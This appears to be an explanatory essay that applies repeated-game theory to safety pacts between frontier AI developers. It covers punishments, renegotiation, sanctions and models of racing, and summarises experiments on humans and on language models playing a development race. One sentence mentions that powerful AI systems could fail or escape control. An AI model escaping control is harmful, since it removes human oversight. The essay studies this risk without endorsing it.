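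Contrition does not help, however, when one side misperceives what the other did. If A was careful but B wrongly believes A cut corners, B retaliates and A sees an unprovoked attack. Neither thinks it has done anything wrong, so the feud starts as before. Generosity still works because it doesn't depend on knowing who was at fault. Firms judging each other's safety work from outside will probably misread each other more often than they cut corners by accident, so some generosity is worthwhile.

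### People in the laboratory

Tournament programs follow the rules their programmers chose, and other people may not reason the same way. Psychologists had used the repeated prisoner's dilemma for years before the tournaments, so often that Axelrod called it the *E. coli* of social psychology. They found that the amount of cooperation varied with the context of the game, the individual players and the relationship between them. Axelrod didn't think these experiments taught much about playing well, since nearly all the subjects were new to the formal game. But people did cooperate a good deal with opponents that followed tit for tat.

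Later experiments tested the theory of repeated games more directly. Experimenters cannot have people play forever, so they end the game at random, and the probability of another round serves as the discount factor δ. Dal Bó found in experiments of this kind that people respond to the shadow of the future.

The threshold itself is a poorer guide to whether people cooperate. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette later found that cooperation could fail to take hold even where δ was high enough for it to be an equilibrium. A likely reason is that players in the laboratory usually meet strangers, and so have the same doubts about each other that can stop even patient firms from starting to cooperate.

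Restraint also depends on how much a player loses by wrongly expecting the other to reciprocate. If the careful victim of a corner-cutter lost 4 points instead of earning nothing, the threshold would still be 1/2. But at a δ of 0.855, a firm would need to be about 34 percent sure that its rival would reciprocate, up from about 9 percent, before starting careful was worth the risk. Two experiments, or two industries, with the same δ and the same threshold can therefore produce quite different amounts of restraint.

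Researchers can also infer from a player's moves which rule the player was probably following. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette and a later study to support the view that rules like tit for tat are among the most common in such experiments. Unconditional care and unconditional corner-cutting are also among the most common, so a player can expect to meet some people who will respond to its conduct and some who won't.

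### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people behave this way when the game is a race to develop technology. They recruited 471 people on the online platform Prolific, and their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. They then saw each other's choice and how far both companies had advanced.

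The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that chance, and the loser faced no such risk.

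Players also earned a small payoff in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while a lone Unsafe player earned 2.4 and its Safe rival 0.6. Because mutual Unsafe play paid more than mutual Safe play, each round was a Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold formula gives a minimum δ of 3.5 for these payoffs, but δ cannot exceed 1, so the prospect of more such rounds could not have kept anyone Safe. Safety could still be worthwhile because of the prize and the risk of losing it.

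| Maximum setback risk | Each player if both always play Safe | Each player if both always play Unsafe | Player who always plays Unsafe against a rival who always plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

Over the whole race, mutual Safe play was much better for both players in the two groups with higher risk, but it was not stable. A player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always played Safe would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that player would face a setback risk of under 7 percent and could expect about 103 points. Tit for tat tended to lose narrowly in Axelrod's tournaments, which barely affected its total score, but in this race a narrow loss could mean losing the prize.

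Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict who would do so.

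The researchers then added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but it is hard to interpret because they ran this group later and 67 of its 97 analysed members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk groups were no longer significant.

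In analyses not registered in advance, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round, after allowing for the risk level, the player's own last move and the gap between the two players. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

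The strength of this evidence depends partly on the method. The researchers had registered a type of analysis that allows each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. With that method, the estimated effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large and just missed the usual standard of significance. The difference may arise because some pairs played Unsafe more than others. But a pair could also have acquired that tendency through early retaliation, in which case the registered analysis would underestimate the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their estimates as associations and warn against reading them as the effect of one move on the next.

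The paper takes its title from the finding that falling behind led to Unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for reciprocity. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often when both players had just played Safe. This effect is barely significant in the fullest version of the main analysis, and it stops being significant if the researchers leave out the player's first move. The relationship also changes after the player's own Unsafe move.

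Even so, the experiment can't show whether players copied an Unsafe opponent to discipline it or to keep up with it. In the running example, B copies A's corner-cutting to make it unprofitable. In the race, a player who stays Safe after the opponent has played Unsafe risks falling further behind and losing the prize, so copying makes sense even for a player with no wish to punish. The difference matters for a safety pact because a rival that speeds up only to keep pace may have no interest in slowing down again when the offender does.

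The setting was also simpler than any industry. Players could not talk to each other, each race had only two companies, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The stakes were a few pounds. But players could see exactly what their rival had done in every round, which should have made restraint easier to sustain, yet more than half of all choices were Unsafe.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same two-player race to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for the human players. Most models kept to a narrow range of behavior, while people varied widely. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely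 predicted what GPT-5-nano did. Telling a model to act as a more risk-seeking executive raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules almost perfectly but often lost track of the state of the race. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

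## What makes a threat of punishment believable?

A computer program that follows tit for tat retaliates because its code requires it, but a firm can reconsider. Suppose A and B both follow tit for tat and A cuts corners one year. If B retaliates, the firms take turns cutting corners and B earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B forgives A, both go back to being careful and B earns 3 a year. At a δ of 0.855, retaliating is worth about 18.6 to B and forgiving about 20.7. Tit for tat deters A only if δ is at least 2/3, but forgiving is better for B at any δ above 2/3. If A has worked this out, B's threat does not restrain it.

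Rasmusen gives the standard example of an empty threat. A chain store faces a possible newcomer in each of twenty markets, one after another, and threatens to fight every one of them with ruinously low prices. If the newcomers believe the threat, they all stay out and it costs the store nothing. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if a newcomer did enter the twentieth market, the store would share it, because fighting would lose money and there would be no later newcomers to deter. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth market would not deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

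Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. A subgame is whatever remains of a game after a given history, including a history that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. Strategies are subgame-perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In a repeated game with discounting, it is enough to check that no player, after any history, gains by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it. The chain store's vow fails this test in the twentieth market, and tit for tat fails it in the year after a breach.

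### Giving the punisher a reason to punish

The simplest believable punishment is a return to the one-shot outcome, as in Friedman's theorem and grim trigger. It is believable because B is already making its best reply in that outcome. However, it can't hurt A more than ordinary competition would.

Harsher punishments often hurt the punisher too, so the punisher may need to face a threat of its own to follow through. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an early solution by Aumann and Shapley, and by Rubinstein, for players who do not discount the future. Players punish anyone who refuses to punish an offender, then anyone who refuses to punish that refuser, and so on.

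Fudenberg and Maskin show how this can fail once players discount the future. In their example, two players earn 1 each if both choose C and lose 1 each if both choose D. If only one chooses D, it loses 2 and the other gets 0, so punishing by choosing D hurts the punisher more than the victim. Suppose the players follow a pattern that earns each of them 0.5 a round on average, and one gains 1 by breaking it. Even without discounting, the punishment must last 3 rounds to outweigh that gain. The punisher will carry out those 3 rounds only if it would otherwise face 17 rounds of punishment itself, and enforcing those 17 rounds takes a threat of 87 more. With discounting, such distant rounds count for too little to keep the threats believable.

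Their own theorem avoids this chain because its punishment restarts whenever a player resists it and, with three or more players, ends with a reward for the punishers.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, built a general theory on punishments of this kind. A simple strategy profile has one path for normal play and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player departs from the current path, including a punishment path, that player's own punishment starts from the beginning. Abreu showed that these simple profiles can sustain any outcome that more complicated strategies can, if each punishment is the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium for the player being punished.

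A punishment can be severe without lasting long, as Abreu showed in 1986 for markets with a few sellers. Suppose in the running example that each firm needs a licence from the other. If both withhold their licences for a year, each loses 2. A firm that grants its licence while the other withholds earns 0, because it still collects fees. After a breach, both firms withhold for one year and then go back to being careful. If either grants its licence early, the year starts again.

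At a δ of 0.4, a loss of 2 followed by 3 in every later year is worth 0 today. A firm that backs out of the punishment earns 0 this year and faces the same punishment next year, so it gains nothing. Cutting corners therefore earns 5 followed by a punishment worth 0, the same total as constant care. The firms can stay careful at any δ of 0.4 or more, compared with 0.5 under grim trigger. One bad year has the same effect as holding the offender to 0 for ever, because the return to normal gives both firms a reason to accept the loss.

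In Abreu's theory, which covers games where players choose at the same time in each round, the punishment need only depend on who the offender is. Mailath, Nocke and White show in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that this can fail when players move in turn within a round. Some outcomes then require a punishment that also depends on what the offender did.

### The temptation to forgive

Subgame perfection guarantees that neither firm would back out of a punishment alone, but the two might still agree to call it off. Under grim trigger at a δ of 0.855, a breach by A leaves each firm with future payoffs worth about 6.9, compared with about 20.7 if they carried on as before. B therefore has good reason to propose carrying on, and A has good reason to accept. If A foresees this, it can expect to earn 5 now by cutting corners and lose nothing later. Forgiving one breach may encourage the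 next, but both firms would gain by forgiving that one too.

Farrell and Maskin made this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), and Bernheim and Ray developed the same idea independently. Farrell and Maskin think it inconsistent to claim that restraint can last because its collapse is a believable threat. If players believe they can sustain restraint, they will not give it up just because one of them once cheated. The same objection applies to the year of withheld licences, since both firms would gain by skipping it.

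Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise under it is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because both firms are better off before a breach than after one. Permanent corner-cutting passes because only one situation can arise under it.

The objection assumes that firms can talk freely after a breach and will believe each other's promises. A firm that has just lost its market to a cheat may be less trusting. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position, in which past conduct can influence which outcome follows but cannot hold the players to an outcome when both would prefer another.

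### Penance

*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Van Damme, 1986) answers the objection by showing that players who are patient enough can sustain mutual care with a punishment that always benefits the punisher. As a review of the published article (1989) points out, the usual proof of the folk theorem relies on punishers who act only because the offender would otherwise punish them for being lenient. A punisher who gains from punishing doesn't need that pressure.

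In the running example, the offender does penance by staying careful for a round while its rival cuts corners. Suppose A cuts corners in year one while B is careful. In year two A is careful and B cuts corners, so A earns 0 and B earns 5. From year three both are careful again. B has no reason to forgive A by staying careful in year two, because that would earn it 3 instead of 5. But B still loses overall, because the extra 2 it earns in year two does not make up for the 3 it lost in year one.

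A has the same choice as against tit for tat. It can get 5 and then 0, or 3 in both years, so the penance deters A only if δ is at least 2/3.

A must also be willing to do the penance. If it accepts, it earns 0 this year and 3 next year. If it cuts corners again, it earns 1 this year, because B is cutting corners too, and must do its penance next year instead, earning 0. Both courses lead back to mutual care after that, so A accepts if

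3δ ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 1/3.

Any firm patient enough to be deterred by the penance is therefore patient enough to accept it. But the penance deters only if δ is at least 2/3, whereas grim trigger needs only 1/2. At a δ of 0.855, a breach lowers A's total payoff by about 0.6, compared with about 9.8 under grim trigger. One year of penance deters a firm only if it could earn no more than about 5.6 by being the only one to cut corners, while the limit under grim trigger is about 14.8.

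A longer penance deters more strongly but is harder to accept. If it lasts two years, A accepts only if 3δ² is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.58. The firms can do better by tossing a coin after each year of penance to decide whether it ends. Deterrence and acceptance then both require δ to be at least 1/2. This agrees with van Damme's result, which Farrell and Maskin report in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989). In the prisoner's dilemma, punishments that survive renegotiation can sustain mutual care at the same discount factors as other subgame-perfect punishments.

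Believable punishment is harder to achieve in some other games. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price with identical products can share the full monopoly profit only if neither firm's share is much below a third. If one firm's share is smaller, no punishment can hurt it enough to deter cheating while leaving its rival at least as well off as before. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that patient players in almost any two-player game still have some efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The penance calculation does not depend on that step.

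### Who bears the cost of punishment

Penance works because A loses by it and B does not. A punishment is targeted if only the offender loses by it, and indiscriminate if the punisher or bystanders lose too. The people who use B's product in year two are bystanders, and they get a product that B has not fully tested. Penance is therefore targeted between the two firms but indiscriminate toward the public.

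A fine would avoid this. Suppose A pays B 2.5 at the start of year two and both firms stay careful. A ends the year with 0.5 and B with 5.5, so both do better than under the penance, which B can still impose if A refuses to pay. Kranz (2011), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, shows that when players can make such payments, punishments that start harshly and then return to normal are enough to reach every equilibrium payoff.

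| Punishment after A's breach | A earns in the first year of punishment | B earns in that year | Firms cutting corners in that year | Minimum δ to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut corners for ever | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Both withhold licences for one year | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A does penance for one year | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A pays B a fine of 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.80 |

A larger fine would deter A at a lower δ. The fine's main drawback is that A and B must agree that A broke the rules, and rival firms rarely have a procedure for settling that.

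Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared irrigation systems, fisheries and mountain pastures whose users had made their own rules for sharing them, some of which had lasted for centuries. In the long-lived systems, people who broke the rules usually faced graduated sanctions, which began with a very small fine and rose with repeated or serious offences, sometimes as far as banishment. Ostrom reports knowing of no case in which users responded to a single breach by all abandoning the rules, as grim trigger requires. In an irrigation system, that would mean every farmer taking water out of turn because one had done so.

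The Spanish irrigation community of Castellón recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The fines were at most a few pennies, although the rules allowed much more. The official in charge of the canal kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser kept the rest, so both profited from punishment, as punishers do in van Damme's equilibrium. Ostrom estimates that farmers had some 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and about 200 thefts were recorded. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have stolen water at only about 3 percent of these opportunities.

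Fines this small cannot have outweighed the value of the water in a dry year. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ostrom suggests that the first sanction works mainly as information. The offender learns that others noticed, that they would probably notice anyone else who broke the rules, and that the community still trusts the offender. A heavy fine on someone who made a mistake or faced an emergency could cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply. Harshness does no harm in Abreu's theory, where an effective punishment never has to happen, but people in a village do break rules by accident or in need, so harsh penalties there do harm.

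Forgiving rule-breakers did not always destroy systems for managing shared resources. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone took more wood from the common land than the rules allowed. Inspectors kept quiet because they thought the villagers were desperate and the problem would pass. The villagers still limited what they took, and the commons survived. The renegotiation argument predicts that such leniency would invite further breaches, but the villagers could see that the inspectors were lenient because of the hardship and that the leniency would end with it.

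These communities were small, and the people with most to lose from cheating were often well placed to see it. In the Turkish fishery at Alanya, boats took turns at the best sites, so a fisher would notice at once if someone stole their turn. A later review of 33 studies, which Ostrom reports in the 2009 chapter, found moderate or strong support for her principles of lasting self-government in 73 percent of the studies. But that figure covers all eight principles, so it does not show how much graduated sanctions contribute.

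Banishment, the harshest of these sanctions, can hurt the members who remain as well as the offender. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) considers groups whose members do not want the group to shrink. Their reluctance makes the threat of expulsion less believable, but the paper shows that it can still work. A safety pact that expelled a member would also lose whatever influence it had over that firm's testing.

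## Can AI developers punish a corner-cutter by racing faster?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, compete largely on speed. For them, cutting corners often means racing, or developing capability as fast as possible. The careful alternative is pacing, or advancing capability only as fast as safety work. If one developer starts to race, its rivals can retaliate most easily by racing too. But this exposes them, and everyone outside the industry, to the danger they wanted to avoid. A price war after a cartel collapses at least gives customers cheaper goods, while a race between AI developers gives the public less tested systems.

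Some heads of these companies have said they would slow down if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant it, their companies prefer mutual care to mutual corner-cutting, as the running example requires. They lack a way to enforce an agreement, and a threat to race might provide one.

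### A race against a moving threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) test this idea in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model with two firms. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so capability can stay level but never fall. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle at that time, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

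There is no risk of a disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for ever. The hazard rate depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so the follower doesn't raise it, however fast it moves.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

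e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount later profits at a rate r.

Suppose r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. Fudenberg and Koh do not specify the unit of time, but if it is ten years, the firms discount the future at about 30 percent a year. Their profits grow at about 5 percent a year if both pace and 10 percent if both race. If only one races, its profits grow at 15 percent a year and its rival's do not grow.

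A stream of profits that grows at rate x, and that a disaster may end at hazard λ, is worth 1/(r − x + λ) times its starting rate. Firms that pace together stay on the threshold, where the hazard is zero, so each earns

1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40,

or four years of profits at the starting rate. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard jumps to a constant λ as soon as the leader passes the threshold. Firms that race together from the threshold then earn

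1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

The same formula gives the value of racing alone, 1/(1.5 + λ), and of pacing alone while the rival races, 1/(3 + λ).

| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 11% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

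### Where the threat works

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the threat of a race cannot deter either firm from breaking a pact to pace. Either firm can also earn at least 0.43 by racing, whatever its rival does, so there is no equilibrium in which both pace forever.

At 0.7, the four payoffs fall in the same order as the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the running example, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by racing alone, but both do worse if they race together than if they both hold back. Grim trigger works here, with an endless race as the punishment. The threat is believable because a firm whose rival is racing earns 0.37 by racing too and only 0.27 by holding back.

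At 1.2, a firm that races alone earns 0.37, less than the 0.40 it would earn by pacing. Fear of the disaster is therefore enough to keep it pacing, even if it knew that its rival would never retaliate. The threat of an endless race is also no longer believable, because the firm in front would not want to continue it. With a long lead over a rival that always races, that firm would earn about 0.33 by dropping back to the pace of safety and 0.31 by racing on.

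The cutoffs between these cases come from comparing the hazard with the extra growth that racing brings. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, which is 1. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two numbers divide the possible hazards into three regions. They mostly consider strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not how they got there.

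- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and lasting pacing is not.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of position is not.

If the hazard rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

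When strategies can depend on the whole history and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. Patience does not appear directly in this condition, and the cutoffs do not depend on r when the hazard is constant. Firms in this model see each other's speed continuously and respond at once, so a firm that starts to race never collects the 0.45 from racing alone. In the running example, δ had to be at least 1/2 because A could collect its 5 for a whole round before B reacted. A firm that could hide its progress for a while could likewise collect the payoff from racing alone.

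Retaliation can be temporary. If both firms respond to a breach at once, they can then pause until safety catches up and resume pacing. This milder response sustains pacing at the same hazards as grim trigger, and it avoids the objection that both firms would want to call off an endless punishment. The offender gains nothing from the breach because its rival keeps level with it throughout.

The speed of safety work also matters. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, where no threat could restrain firms before, they would then pace without one, because pacing would slow their growth only slightly. Safety research may therefore do more to sustain a pact than a harsher penalty would.

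Some writers doubt that racing is ever sensible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If developers came to agree, their threat to race would be a bluff, but they would also need it less. The case with a hazard of 1.2 has the same structure.

### Starting to pace

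In the middle region both firms prefer pacing, but each will still race if it expects the other to, and a firm cannot always change this by setting an example.

In one case that Fudenberg and Koh give, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. The case has the same r, α, β and g and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold, and its rival would need two years to draw level if the leader paced. If the rival will race whatever happens, pacing until it draws level is worth 0.340 to the leader, while racing on is worth 0.345. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the value of pacing rises to 0.370, and the leader does better to pace.

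Other models differ on how rivals would respond to one firm's restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

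Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In this model, several AI labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. With three labs and the prize size Gan assumes, if one lab holds back a little, its rivals don't change their speed. With a smaller prize, they would speed up. If the lab holds back a lot, its rivals slow down, but only part of the way. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

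If the firms are already above the threshold when they agree to slow down, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. In the worked example, two level firms would be willing to wait at most about eight months at a hazard of 0.7 and about 22 months at 1.2. If safety needed longer to catch up, racing on would earn more for each firm and for the two combined. An agreement to slow down is therefore much easier to start before capability has moved far ahead of safety.

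### What the result depends on

Assuming that only the leader causes danger may understate the risk of retaliation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races because its rival has broken the pact adds no risk unless it overtakes that rival. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, and each lab adds to the hazard.

Suppose each firm above the threshold adds half of the hazard of 1.2. A lone racer then faces a hazard of only 0.6 and earns 0.48, more than the 0.40 from pacing, so fear of disaster no longer restrains it and the firms need the threat of retaliation. That threat is believable because carrying it out raises the rival's own payoff from 0.28 to 0.31, but it also raises the chance of disaster from about 6 percent a year to about 11 percent.

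Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the source of the danger. A follower adds little risk if the danger lies mainly in reaching a new level of capability for the first time, but a great deal if every powerful system can fail or escape control on its own.

#### More than two firms

In Gan's calculations, labs are more tempted to race when they have more rivals. The calculations cover a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Two racing labs use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, three use 50 percent, and four use 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe over the period is 53, 75 and 81 percent, respectively. These figures illustrate the direction of the effect and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent probability from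 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at an assumed speed.

Gan's labs choose their speed once and cannot retaliate, so the outcome depends on how tempted they are to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond at once, so what matters is whether they would gain by racing together. A third firm could help in that setting. If each rival's progress lowered a firm's profits at the rate β = 1, and α were still 2, the profits of three firms racing together would not grow, and pacing would be better at any hazard. *Racing to Ruin* contains a similar argument for any number of firms. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that must decide when to stop developing for good. Each can stop safely if it knows that the others will see it stop and that the last firm left would also want to stop.

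Real developers are somewhere between these models. They can respond to one another, but not at once.

#### A shared disaster

The threat also depends on the disaster ending both firms' profits. If one firm believes its business would survive half of all disasters intact, it would treat a hazard of 0.7 as 0.35, which is below the lower cutoff, and would prefer the race to the pact. A firm may reason this way if it expects the government to rescue it, or expects an accident to ruin only the rival that caused it.

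The firms must also agree about the risk. If A thinks the hazard is 0.3 and B thinks it is 0.7, A expects to gain from the race that B threatens to start, so the threat does not deter A even if B is right about the danger. Such a threat can sustain a pact only if the least worried member also expects to lose from a race. Both firms must also know where the safety threshold is, but AI developers have no agreed measure of capability or safety by which to judge when they have crossed it.

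The threat also would not restrain a rival that would keep racing whatever the consequences. Fudenberg and Koh add such rivals to their model in *Racing to Ruin*, along with some delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Developers who describe a competitor as reckless may therefore weaken their own reasons to hold back.

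#### Losses to the public

Finally, the firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also gave weight to others' losses. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms are content to race, although on average a disaster would come after about 33 years. The public might strongly prefer that they not race, but no threat between the firms would stop them.

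Cooperation can also lead the firms to take more risk. Under some conditions, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This requires a firm's profits to grow fast enough during its turn to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, and with the numbers used here they do not. Still, developers who reliably keep an agreement with each other may have agreed to something dangerous.

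### Other ways to punish a developer

A sanction that hurts only the offender would let the other developers keep pacing. In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.7, racing alone is worth about 0.45 and pacing 0.40, so permanently taking 12 percent of the offender's profits would deter it, even if its rival never sped up. At a hazard of 0.3, the sanction would have to take 28 percent. Both firms prefer the race at that hazard, so an outsider would probably have to impose it.

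| Response to a breach | Cost to those who impose it | Cost to bystanders | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals race too | Lower profits than under the pact, and more risk | More risk | Each rival can do it alone, but it may be hard to stop |
| Offender slows down until rivals catch up | None, because they gain ground | Small if rivals catch up carefully | The offender has to accept it |
| Loss of chips or cloud computing | Suppliers lose sales | The offender's customers may lose a service | Suppliers have to act together |
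| Exclusion from shared testing | Members lose sight of the offender's models | Less tested models | It hurts only a firm that values the tests |
| Exposure | Small | Small | Others have to believe it and react |
| Sabotage between states | Counter-attack, possibly war | Potentially enormous | It needs good intelligence and a willingness to escalate |

The industry's latest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the labs race as hard as before because the accord does not change the reward for speed.

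#### Waiting for the others

An offender can do a kind of penance by slowing down while its rivals catch up. The rivals gain from this, so here too they have no reason to forgive it early. If only the leader causes danger, their catching up also adds no risk, because they are moving through levels of capability that the offender has already reached.

But the offender has to find the wait worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader on the safety threshold will keep to the pace of safety only if its rivals can catch up within about two years. If its lead is longer, it earns more by racing on. At a hazard of 1.2, it will wait however long its rivals take, but at that hazard the pact holds without punishment. Penance therefore works best for small breaches that the others discover early.

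The offender could also give up its lead by sharing what it has learned, which may be safer than letting rivals rush to repeat its work. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a related bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and, in return, the laggard does not pursue the most dangerous technology. Because the leader has already tested what it shares, the laggard can avoid repeating its mistakes.

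Paying the laggard to stay out would often fail because the laggard would foresee that the leader, once far enough ahead, would have no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. When the reward for being first is high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager compare this bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

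Full publication would go further. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But foreign rivals outside the agreement, and anyone else, would also have access to the findings.

#### Chips, shared models and shared tests

Frontier development needs enormous amounts of computing power, so a developer that lost its supply of chips or its cloud provider could not race for long. This punishment would not require rivals to take any extra risk. Suppliers would bear part of the cost by losing a large customer, and each would be tempted to leave the refusal to others. Some suppliers also have mixed interests. Google, for example, rents out computing power and builds its own frontier models, so the offender could reasonably ask whether it was being punished for breaking the rules or for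 competing. A joint refusal to supply might also conflict with competition law.

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) proposes making such sanctions automatic. Developers would form a consortium, publicly commit to a detailed plan before each major training run, and share their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A member that committed a serious breach would lose access to the shared weights, some of its computing power and its place in the consortium within 72 hours of verification. Minor breaches would bring a warning, and an expelled member would have a way to rejoin.

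Automatic sanctions would address the temptation to forgive, since nobody would have to decide whether to punish. But they would also take effect when a developer had been wrongly found in breach. The 72 hours begin only once somebody has verified the breach, and verification may be the slowest step. Even in Young's model, an audit of a rule-breaking developer detects the breach only 80 percent of the time.

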